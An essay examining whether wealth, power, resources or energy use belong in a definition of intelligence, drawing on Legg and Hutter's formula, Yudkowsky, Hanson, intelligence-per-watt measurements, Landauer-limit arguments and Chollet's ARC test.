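Options are most valuable to an agent that doesn't know what it will need. Suppose food will drop into one of 100 cells, all equally likely, and the agent on the grid must reach it within three moves. The agent has a 25 per cent chance if it waits on open ground and a 4 per cent chance if it waits at the end of the corridor. But if it learns that the food always drops at the end of the corridor, more than three moves from the open ground, it should wait at the end of the corridor. Moving there raises its chance of success from zero to 100 per cent and lowers its empowerment from 4.6 bits to 2. The agent gives up options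 because it knows more, but under the clause it would be rated less intelligent for doing so.

Keeping options open is therefore often a useful strategy, but it doesn't belong in the definition of intelligence. The contributor comes close to admitting this, writing that the more intelligent system is "often" the one that builds up future control, and that the aim is to be able to do "the right work later", which implies a goal. If that goal lies in the future and the system can't be sure what reaching it will take, keeping its options open already counts as intelligent under a definition based on reaching goals. The clause could still break ties. If two chess players win equally quickly and surely, the one who keeps her queen has something left in case she miscalculated.

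## The head of state, the billionaire and the AI model with a budget

Money gives a person more options than almost anything else they can own, because it can buy food, labour, electricity or advice, and the owner can decide later which to buy. Under the LessWrong definition, the ability to "recruit" such resources counts towards intelligence. If that is right, a president becomes more intelligent when they take command of an army, and an AI model becomes more intelligent when someone gives it a bank account.

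### Power and wealth

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks all three are clever and competent, but he accepted the objection because he had defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

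Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust. A president can move an army because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. An outgoing president loses that power as soon as a successor takes office, despite being just as intelligent as before. Patel thinks we tend to overlook this because games like Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning far more purely than politics does.

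Intelligence can still help people gain power. A politician with ten more IQ points might well get more done, and someone with an IQ of 70 would be very unlikely to become president. But charm and a taste for risk help too, and few people would call those intelligence.

The connection may be closer for groups. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but average IQ correlates strongly with how well a country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. This would help explain why energy use looks like a better sign of intelligence in civilisations than in individuals. The national figures are weak evidence, though, because rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores.

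Michael Aird similarly objected on LessWrong that a billion dollars would vastly increase his "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, without making him any more intelligent. Physical strength, good looks and friends in government would help him too.

Aird suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, whereas wealth mainly helps with carrying them out. A billion dollars would only help someone with a bad plan pursue it faster. The distinction is useful, but a billionaire can also pay people to choose her plans. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was blogging in 2008, described wealth as a way of "outsourcing intelligence", since anyone can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. If a billionaire always takes her advisers' advice, her plans will be as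 good as theirs, but we still wouldn't say she was as intelligent as they are.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The informal definition is a summary of a formal one, which handles money better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum covers every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

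- *π* is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment. It is also a rule, which takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
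- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. Suppose a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total reward can't exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its *V* is 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads has a *V* of 0.25. If the shortest program for the game is 20 bits long, the game adds 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷, to the first agent's score and half as much to the second's.

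A game that needed 30 bits would count 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The reward defines the goal, so the formula doesn't need a separate symbol for it. An agent scores well only if it can earn many kinds of reward. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had earned rewards would score higher.

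### Where the money goes

The formula puts every agent in the same environments with the same list of possible actions. Wealth affects what an agent's actions achieve, for example whether an order for steel is delivered, so it is part of the environment *μ*. If one agent starts with a billion dollars in some environment, every other agent does too.

Suppose two people have to get a bridge built, and we score each from 0 to 1 in two versions of the task.

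| | No money | A billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Careless planner | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the careless planner has the billion dollars, she scores 0.7 and the careful planner scores 0.5. Anyone applying the informal definition to them as they are would conclude that the careless planner is more intelligent. Under the formula, each has to attempt both versions. If the versions have equal weight, the careful planner averages 0.7 and the careless one 0.45. The same reasoning applies to Patel's rulers, because the formula would compare Stalin with other people holding the same office.

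A commenter on Aird's post argued that the mathematics correctly leaves out money because reasoning is all that an agent brings to every environment. Aird replied that strength and charisma seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. In the formula, muscles are part of the environment because they determine what happens when the agent decides to lift something. Charisma is split between the two, since a warm voice is part of the environment and knowing what to say is part of the agent.

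Knowledge is harder to classify than money because it is inside the agent's head. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein by taking actions that Einstein wouldn't think of. Under the formula, though, the password adds almost nothing to his score. If the password is ten characters chosen at random from 62 letters and digits, an environment where it works takes about 60 more bits to specify than a similar one without it, so that environment's weight is about 10¹⁸ times smaller. This is the right result for the password, but the formula treats a doctor's knowledge of drug names in much the same way.

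The formula also leaves out how much computing an agent needs to choose its actions. The rule *π* can be anything, even something no computer could work out, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether the agent is efficient or uses an absurdly large table of ready-made answers. Installing a thousand more processors in a machine before the test may let it follow a better rule and score higher. Its measured intelligence can therefore reflect money already spent on its processors but not money in its bank account.

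Nobody can use the formula to rank actual presidents and billionaires. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter couldn't tell how well a human would do, because our brains specialise in handling what our senses provide.

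The weights are open to dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. Some weights are necessary, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. The choice of weights can decide which agent ranks higher when one does better in simple environments and the other in complex ones, and the mathematics doesn't settle that choice either.

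### Dividing by resources

When a commenter asked Yudkowsky what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, he replied that he didn't equate intelligence with optimisation power alone. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving outcomes that would be unlikely by chance, in many kinds of task, while using few resources. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, summarises this as optimisation power divided by resources used, and concedes that the definition is imprecise.

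The score depends on the resources an agent uses, not those it holds. If a billionaire and a plumber each fix a leak with a five-dollar washer, they score the same. If the billionaire instead buys a new house, she scores much lower.

Yudkowsky divided results by resources mainly because of natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings without foresight. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he argues that human engineers would have produced far better designs with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Judged by results alone, natural selection would look more intelligent than the engineers.

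The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing performance by resources makes little sense. He proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs. Suppose program A solves 60 problems out of 100 with one hour of computing and 70 with ten hours, while program B solves 40 with one hour and 80 with ten. Division gives A a score of 60 problems an hour with one hour and 7 with ten, so A seems to become much less intelligent when it gets more time. The production function keeps all four results, which show that A is better when time is short and that B gains more from extra time.

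Yudkowsky conceded much of this and gave an example of how dividing optimisation by computation can mislead. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computer operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably the better design. The arithmetic supports him. If each guess took one operation, blind guessing would need about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, operations to hit a 40-bit target, only about 10% more than the first mind used. Hitting an 80-bit target would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 600 billion times as many as the second mind used.

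Yudkowsky was less impressed by Hanson's alternative, which was to look at how much output rises when an input rises slightly. He pointed out that this is also a division, of a little extra output by a little extra input. Hanson himself admitted that it is hard to say which of a system's inputs and features should count as its intelligence. A production function for building bridges would have money, steel and the planner's skill as inputs, but we would already have to know which of them to call intelligence.

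### Resources without a common unit

Division also requires adding up the resources, which is impossible without a common unit. Suppose program A uses two hours of processor time and one gigabyte of memory, and program B gets the same result with one hour and three gigabytes. If an hour and a gigabyte each cost $1, A costs $3 and B costs $4, so A is more efficient. If the price of an hour rises to $3, A costs $7 and B costs $6, so B is now more efficient, although neither program has changed.

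Economists use market prices to compare unlike things, but Yudkowsky objects that people set those prices, and a society with stupid investors will get stupid prices. Market prices also can't help us judge how intelligent a whole economy is, since a more capable economy might value the same things differently. We can't infer the right prices from how a mind behaves, either. If a program gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the program may be bad at using memory.

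Some resources can't be counted even in their own units. Yudkowsky asks how much he has used if he draws on a thousand different memories to write an essay. They are all still there afterwards, and none could have replaced another. A president's authority is similar, because it can grow after a well-judged order. Converting everything into joules wouldn't solve the problem. Computing and labour both use energy, but a president uses no more of it to give an order to an army than to order lunch.

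Yudkowsky eventually called the division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering. We can then call one system more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and otherwise we can't rank them. This is sensible, but it rarely lets us compare the powerful. The president has more authority and the billionaire has more money, so we can infer little about who is more intelligent from what they each achieve.

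Legg and Hutter reject the division. They consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They accept that efficiency is very important to people who build AI, but treat it as a separate quantity. The example is persuasive because the rat would solve the same problems as a human, even though it would be more astonishing and biologists would learn more from studying it. Evolution is a harder case for them, because their formula also ignores how long a system took to reach the rule it follows.

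Efficiency can also be the wrong standard. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another, so efficiency matters only while an agent has other goals that need the same resource. A dying man who spends all his savings on a treatment that saves his life gets very few bits of optimization per dollar, but he has made no mistake if he wanted nothing else as much.

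### Do the most able people command the most resources?

Wealth would be good evidence of intelligence if high ability usually brought great resources. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) tested this using Swedish records of 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory cognitive test for military service. Overall, there was a strong positive relationship between scores and earnings, but above €60,000 a year average ability stopped rising with pay. It levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115, which roughly one person in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

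Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. This finding is the study's closest evidence on Patel's heads of state.

The modest average ability of the highest earners is not very surprising. Suppose ability and pay (on a logarithmic scale) both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. Men whose pay is 2.5 standard deviations above average would then be only one standard deviation above average in ability, because other causes of high pay would also have favoured them. This is enough to explain Patel's observation that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest. It doesn't explain the levelling off, because with these bell curves average ability would keep rising with pay. For the levelling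 off, Keuschnigg and his colleagues suggest family background and early success leading to more success, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) also mentions luck.

The levelling off may not be real, however. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top, both for the average ability of people at each level of earnings and for the average earnings of people at each level of ability. Until someone explains the disagreement, it would be unwise to rely much on the plateau. The Swedish study also covers only men's wages, and a billionaire's fortune rarely comes from wages.

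Both studies treat ability and earnings as separate quantities. The army's test measured how well the men solved problems, regardless of what they owned. If intelligence were just command of resources, the tax records would have been enough to measure it.

### One model in two set-ups

The LessWrong contributor deals with resources differently, by splitting intelligence into three. *Intrinsic intelligence* is how good the system's model of the world and its rule for acting are. *Effective intelligence* is how much energy and other resources the system can steer. *Autonomy* is how far it can keep itself going without outside help. According to the contributor, giving an AI model a memory, internet access and a budget leaves its intrinsic intelligence about the same but greatly raises its effective intelligence. Its autonomy stays low as long as people have to pay for its electricity and repair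 its servers.

This describes the president and the billionaire well. A president's effective intelligence rises sharply on inauguration day, while their intrinsic intelligence stays the same. But effective intelligence is defined as an amount of energy and resources, so it brings back the quantity of energy that the contributor's main definition excludes. Stalin ranks very high again by that measure, and "power" would be a clearer name for it. Intrinsic intelligence is much closer to what Legg and Hutter measure, and its definition doesn't mention energy.

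The division between intrinsic and effective intelligence is also incomplete. Suppose researchers tested an AI model on unfamiliar interactive puzzles through a harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and passes on its moves. The model solved 63 per cent of the puzzles with a standard harness and 100 per cent with one that the model's maker had designed to manage its context, which is the text it can take into account at one time. In a long puzzle, the model's success can depend on which earlier moves stay in its context.

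The model was the same in both set-ups, so its intrinsic intelligence should be the same if that means the quality of the model alone. Its autonomy didn't change either. That seems to leave effective intelligence to explain the difference of 37 percentage points, but the second harness didn't give the model a budget or any new power over the world, and the puzzles and possible moves were the same. With the second harness, the model made better use of information it had already received, which sounds more like intrinsic intelligence.

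Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't settle the matter, because we must first decide what counts as the agent, and the formula allows either of two answers. If the agent is the model together with its harness, the two set-ups are different agents in the same environments, because they choose moves by different rules. The second agent is then more intelligent. If the agent is the model alone, the harness is part of the environment, and the same agent was tested in two environments, one easier than the other. The forum thread *How to measure optimisation power* raises the same problem for Yudkowsky's measure. One participant argues that costs such as processor time and memory already affect a system's score. That is true, but the score then measures the program and its hardware together.

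Examiners face the same choice when they test people. An examiner testing a student's reasoning will let her wear glasses and probably take notes, but may not let her use a calculator. Glasses don't make her more intelligent, although she might fail without them. The examiner has to decide which ability to test, then allow aids that help her show it and forbid those that replace it. A harness that manages the model's memory is more like a pair of glasses if the puzzles should test only reasoning, but it replaces part of the tested ability if they should also test whether the model remembers earlier moves.

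The purpose of the comparison can determine which score to use. The 63 per cent is more useful for comparing models from different companies, as long as every model gets the same standard harness. The 100 per cent is more useful to a customer who will use the model with its maker's own software. A model with no harness can't see the puzzles or make a move, and would score zero, so neither figure measures its "real" intelligence without aids.

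Some aids clearly go too far. Suppose the model had a budget of $1,000 and could hire a person to solve the puzzles. It might score 100 per cent even with the standard harness, but it would deserve credit only for deciding to hire someone, not for the solutions. This follows from the rule that gave the Homeostat credit for its own selections, because the hired person made the selections that solved the puzzles. The rule is harder to apply if the model instead pays for a second copy of itself to check its moves, or for a program that another model wrote last year. We could count the copy as part of the system, since it has the same abilities, or as hired help, since the model had to buy it.

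## Two systems that give the same answers on different amounts of energy

Suppose a company moves a language model from a chip that draws 400 watts to one that draws 200, and the model still gives the same answers at the same speed. The move would make the model half as intelligent if intelligence were defined as energy throughput, and twice as intelligent if it were defined as correct answers divided by power, even though someone typing questions to it couldn't tell that anything had changed.

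If intelligence means controlling energy well, a system that gets the same answers from half the energy should be more intelligent, and this definition seems to favour calling it twice as intelligent. Several recent measures divide by energy or power in this way, though their authors claim less for them than the names suggest.

### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divides the fraction of questions a model answers correctly by the average power its chip draws while answering. The researchers tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on eight kinds of chip. About half of the million questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the others were reasoning problems. Many chat questions have no single correct answer, so another AI model judged whether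 each reply was as good as a larger model's.

The best combination of model and chip improved quickly. Dividing accuracy by the score gives the power in the last column.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 |

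The score increased by a factor of 5.3 in two years, because accuracy increased by a factor of 3.1 and power fell by a factor of 1.7. An ordinary test would have shown the increase in accuracy without measuring power. The fall in power matters for the electricity bill, but it didn't help the model answer more questions.

The comparison closest to the company's move involves Qwen3-32B, which is 69.5 per cent accurate on each of three chips. It scores 0.00197 per watt on Apple's M4 Max, 0.00275 on Nvidia's B200 and 0.00351 on SambaNova's SN40L. Moving it from the Apple chip to the SambaNova chip therefore raises its score by 78 per cent with no change in accuracy.

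Dividing by power can also rank a worse model above a better one. Storing a model's numbers less precisely saves energy but introduces errors. Cutting Qwen3-14B's numbers from 16 bits to 4 lowered its score on a test of graduate-level questions from 54.5 to 49.0 per cent and reduced its energy use by a factor of 3.2. Its accuracy per joule therefore rose by a factor of 2.9.

In the extreme case, a chip could get a high score per watt by guessing at random. One of the tests has ten possible answers to each question, so random guessing gets 10 per cent right. A chip that did this on a thousandth of a watt would score 100 per watt, nearly 30,000 times Qwen3-32B's score on the SambaNova chip.

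In a web summary of their work, Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose the ratio as a target for people who design models and chips, and call accuracy an "imperfect proxy" for what models can do. They don't claim that a more efficient chip makes a model more intelligent. They want to know how much work could move from data centres to personal computers. For 88.7 per cent of the questions, at least one of their small models could handle the task, though nobody would know in advance which one. In a simulation of a day's traffic, software that chose the right model 80 per cent of the time used 64 per cent less energy than sending everything to one large model.

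The ratio is useful for that purpose, much as miles per gallon is useful to someone buying a car. But we can only calculate miles per gallon if we can measure miles. Intelligence per watt likewise needs a measure of intelligence, and it uses accuracy, which is defined without reference to energy.

### Watts or joules

Another problem with dividing by watts is that it favours slow systems. If a chip draws half the power and takes twice as long over each question, it uses the same energy per question as before, but its accuracy per watt doubles.

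In the current revision of the Stanford paper, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 multi-step command-line tasks. On eight data-centre chips, it succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time, drew 1,151 watts and took 2 seconds per task. A compressed copy on an Apple desktop succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, drew 295 watts and took 22 seconds per task. The desktop had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt, but the data-centre chips had 3 times the accuracy per joule.

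A phone does even better per watt. Qwen3-4B got 38.0 per cent on an iPhone drawing 9.5 watts and 44.5 per cent on the Apple desktop drawing 240, so the phone has 22 times the accuracy per watt. (The paper reports a factor of seven, but its printed score for the phone is only a third of the phone's accuracy divided by its power.) But the phone took about ten times as long, so its accuracy per joule is only twice as high.

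Joules are a better measure than watts because the total doesn't depend on how quickly the system uses the energy. However, the number of joules per question does depend on how many other people are using the system at the same time. When a B200 answers one question at a time with Qwen3-8B, it draws 255 watts and uses 6,449 joules per question. When it handles 64 questions together, it draws 883 watts but uses 548 joules per question. If accuracy per joule defined intelligence, the model would be almost twelve times as intelligent when 63 other people were using it too.

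### A lower limit on watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, turns the ratio upside down, so a lower number is better. The measure is

Φ = *P* / *I*,

where *P* is power and *I* is a weighted task score. Each task has a weight for its difficulty and a success rate between 0 and 1. Suppose an easy task has a weight of 1 and a hard one a weight of 3. A system that always succeeds at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one half the time has an *I* of 2.5. If it draws 250 watts, Φ is 100 watts per unit of intelligence.

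Perrier derives a minimum for Φ from Landauer's principle. Let *N* be the smallest number of irreversible operations a task needs, and *F* the overhead, meaning how many times more energy the hardware uses than Landauer's minimum of *kT* ln 2 per bit. The energy is then *F* × *N* × *kT* ln 2. Perrier also assumes that *I* can't exceed *αN*, where *α* is the most task score that one irreversible operation can yield. Dividing the energy by the time taken, *τ*, and then by *I* gives

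Φ ≥ *F* *kT* ln 2 / (*ατ*).

Suppose a system has one second to run and can earn at most one unit of score per billion irreversible operations. At 300 kelvin with no overhead, it needs at least about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts per unit. A 250-watt chip that earned one unit in that second with a billion such operations would have an overhead factor of nearly 90 trillion.

The weak step is the assumption that links intelligence to irreversible operations. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memories, neither of which a system can undo without using energy. But Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. A system could therefore get the same answers with far fewer irreversible operations, though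 it would need more time and memory. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

Perrier's symbols are still useful for describing the company's new chip. Perrier describes, without measurements, how the same image-recognition network, with the same weights, would use different amounts of energy on different hardware. Better hardware lowers *F*, and a better method raises *α*. Hardware can also change *I*, because a slow computer may finish fewer tasks in the time allowed. The company's new chip is as fast as the old one, so *I* stays the same and only Φ halves. On Perrier's account, the model is therefore as intelligent as before and twice as efficient.

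### Bits learned per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi divide learning, rather than test scores, by energy. Suppose a robot may be in any of 1,024 equally likely mazes, so 10 bits identify the right one. It already has 4 of those bits, which leave 64 possible mazes. If it explores until it knows which maze it is in and uses 300 joules, it has learned 6 bits at 0.02 bits per joule. The measure is

efficiency = *I*(state after; environment | state before) / energy used,

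where *I* is now mutual information, and the part after the vertical line makes sure that the robot gets no credit for what it knew already.

Researchers rarely have a list of possible mazes, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest using how much better a model predicts text. Their example compares two Pythia models trained on the same data, one with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 1 billion. Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, imply that the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token (a word or part of one) and the larger needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model would save about 450 million bits.

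Training took an estimated 2.9 billion joules for the smaller model and 7.3 billion for the larger, based on the number of calculations and a rate of 250 billion calculations per joule. Dividing the 450 million bits by the extra 4.4 billion joules gives about 0.1 bits per joule. The limit set by Landauer's principle at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the figure depends on conventions. Using a trillion tokens instead of a billion would give 100 bits per joule for the same two models, and the saving would be 4.5 × 10¹¹ bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model can store only 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the saving can't be the amount it learned. The calculation also assumes that the difference on the last words of passages would hold for every token in ordinary text.

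Even with the text fixed, the ratio tends to fall as a model learns more, because prediction errors usually shrink more slowly as training continues. If the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power of −0.05, each doubling of computing cuts the extra bits gained per joule by slightly more than half. A model would then learn less efficiently near the end of its training than near the start, although it would predict better.

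### When someone else supplies the blank memory

Takahashi and Hayashi prove that bits per joule can grow without limit if the boundary leaves out the supply of blank memory. Suppose a system needs to learn a string of 1,000 unknown bits, and someone hands it 1,000 blank bits, all set to 0. The system learns the whole string by flipping each blank bit where the corresponding unknown bit is 1. If the string begins 1011, the memory then begins 1011 too.

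This procedure destroys no information, because repeating it would flip the same bits back and leave the memory blank. Landauer's minimum therefore doesn't apply, and a system that works slowly enough can do it while releasing as little heat as we like. If it releases 10⁻³⁰ joules, it has learned 10³³ bits per joule, and if it releases a tenth of that, the figure is ten times higher.

Resetting 1,000 used bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Counting that energy brings the maximum back to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. A system also takes longer as it uses less energy, so Takahashi and Hayashi want people to report bits per second as well.

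Their other accounting rules serve the same purpose. Anyone who reports an energy figure should state what it covers, including whether it counts cooling and idle power, and how finely the instruments measure. They should also separate the energy that became heat from the energy the system stored or passed on as work. If a robot uses 1,000 joules from its battery but recovers 200 on its way back down a ramp, dividing its performance by the full 1,000 understates its efficiency.

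With these rules, two laboratories could compare learning methods fairly on the same task. Takahashi and Hayashi present the result as an efficiency report "rather than a universal intelligence score". They add that a system can learn a lot about its environment and still fail to reach its goals.

### Why some cost might belong in the definition

None of these authors defines intelligence by energy efficiency, and the company's new chip suggests they are right not to. But the argument so far relies on the model giving the same answers after the move, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that identical answers don't guarantee equal intelligence.

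Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because it only looks up what its makers worked out beforehand.

A definition that considered the resources a system uses might exclude this machine, since it would need an impossible amount of memory. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character. If so, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible conversations of 1,000 characters, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

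An energy measure rules out the lookup table only if we count the energy needed to blank its memory as well as the energy it uses to answer. Finding one conversation among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 two-way choices, which use 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at Landauer's minimum. A person's brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute of thinking about a reply, so the table is far more efficient if we count only the energy of answering. Blanking its memory takes at least 3 × 10²⁸³ joules, whereas the Sun has given out about 6 × 10⁴³ joules since it formed.

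A small table passes even that test. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, so a table of the best move in each fits on any computer. A program can fill in the table and play perfectly using far less energy than a child's brain uses in an hour of learning the game. The child who works out why the centre square is valuable still seems more intelligent than the table.

Brute-force search gives a better argument for counting energy use. At 250 billion operations per joule, the mind in Yudkowsky's example uses 8 joules to hit an 80-bit target, while a blind guesser uses about 5 × 10¹² joules, slightly more than a kiloton of TNT releases. Most people would call only the first intelligent, even though both reach the same result.

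However, the guesser is stupid because of its method, not its energy use. On a chip that used a thousandth as much energy per guess, it would still need just as many guesses. Energy use is the number of steps multiplied by the energy per step, and only the number of steps depends on the method. Likewise, the company's model is no more intelligent after its move, because it goes through the same steps as before, whereas Block's machine gives the same answers as a person through completely different steps.

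The best reason to count joules anyway is that brains and chips both use energy. Nobody knows what would count as one step in a brain, so we can't compare its steps with a computer's. But comparing joules mixes how well a system thinks with how efficiently its parts use energy.

### Experience as the cost

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different cost in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

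skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

where the difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Chollet measures prior knowledge and experience as information that helps with the task, not in joules. He lists energy among the other costs that a later version might include.

The difference matters when learning takes little energy. Suppose Anna learns a new card game well in 20 games of five minutes each, and her brain uses 120,000 joules. A program reaches the same standard after 200,000 games against itself, at a tenth of a joule per game, and uses 20,000 joules. The program uses a sixth of the energy but needs 10,000 times as many games. Anna is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, as long as her knowledge of other card games doesn't explain why she needed fewer games. That seems right, because someone who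 needs fewer examples will cope better when examples are scarce.

Chollet's definition also excludes the small table for noughts and crosses, which starts with the complete solution and so has no skill left to acquire. The definition is less good at excluding brute-force search, because a program that tests millions of possible rules against three examples uses a lot of computing but very little experience.

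Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, is open to this kind of search. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, therefore publishes the cost per puzzle beside each score. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent in December 2024 at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, about 8,700 times cheaper.

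Customers now get far more for their money, but it is hard to say how much of this progress is in intelligence. Prices cover chips, salaries and profit as well as energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.52 would buy 19 million joules, more than a brain uses in a week, and the model almost certainly used far less than that on one puzzle. The newer model may also have trained on many more puzzles of this kind. Chollet would count that training as experience, but the price per puzzle doesn't include it.

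### A brain and a chip

Perrier starts from the claim that brains are orders of magnitude more efficient than AI systems, as do Takahashi and Hayashi. Whether this is true depends on the task and the system boundary. The Stanford measurements allow a rough comparison of the energy a brain and a model use to answer one question from their mix of chat and reasoning problems. The model is Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025 that got 57.5 per cent of the problems right.

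This comparison counts only the energy used by the B200 chip, not the energy used by the rest of the computer, the cooling or the training. For a person, it likewise counts only the brain, at 20 watts, and not her body or her education. When the chip answers one question at a time, it uses as much energy per question as the brain uses in 5 minutes 22 seconds. When it answers 64 questions at once, it uses as much per question as the brain uses in 27 seconds. A person would answer some of these questions faster than that, but would need much longer for a hard physics problem. Nobody gave people the same questions, so we don't know whose answers would be better.

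At its busiest, the chip draws about 14 watts for each question in progress, which is less than a brain draws. For this small model and this narrow measurement boundary, the brain's advantage of several orders of magnitude disappears.

Including training changes the comparison again. Alibaba reports that it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By Takahashi and Hayashi's estimation method, training a model of this size on that many tokens would take about 7 trillion joules, or roughly 440 times what a brain uses in 25 years. But many people can use copies of the same model. If they ask it a billion questions in total, training adds 7,000 joules to each. If a person answers a million questions in her life, her brain's first 25 years add 16,000 joules to each, though that energy also helped her learn other things, such as how to walk and make friends.

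The model's disadvantage is much larger when measured in experience instead of energy. A person of 25 has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, so the model's training text was around 100,000 times as long, a ratio that better chips would not reduce.
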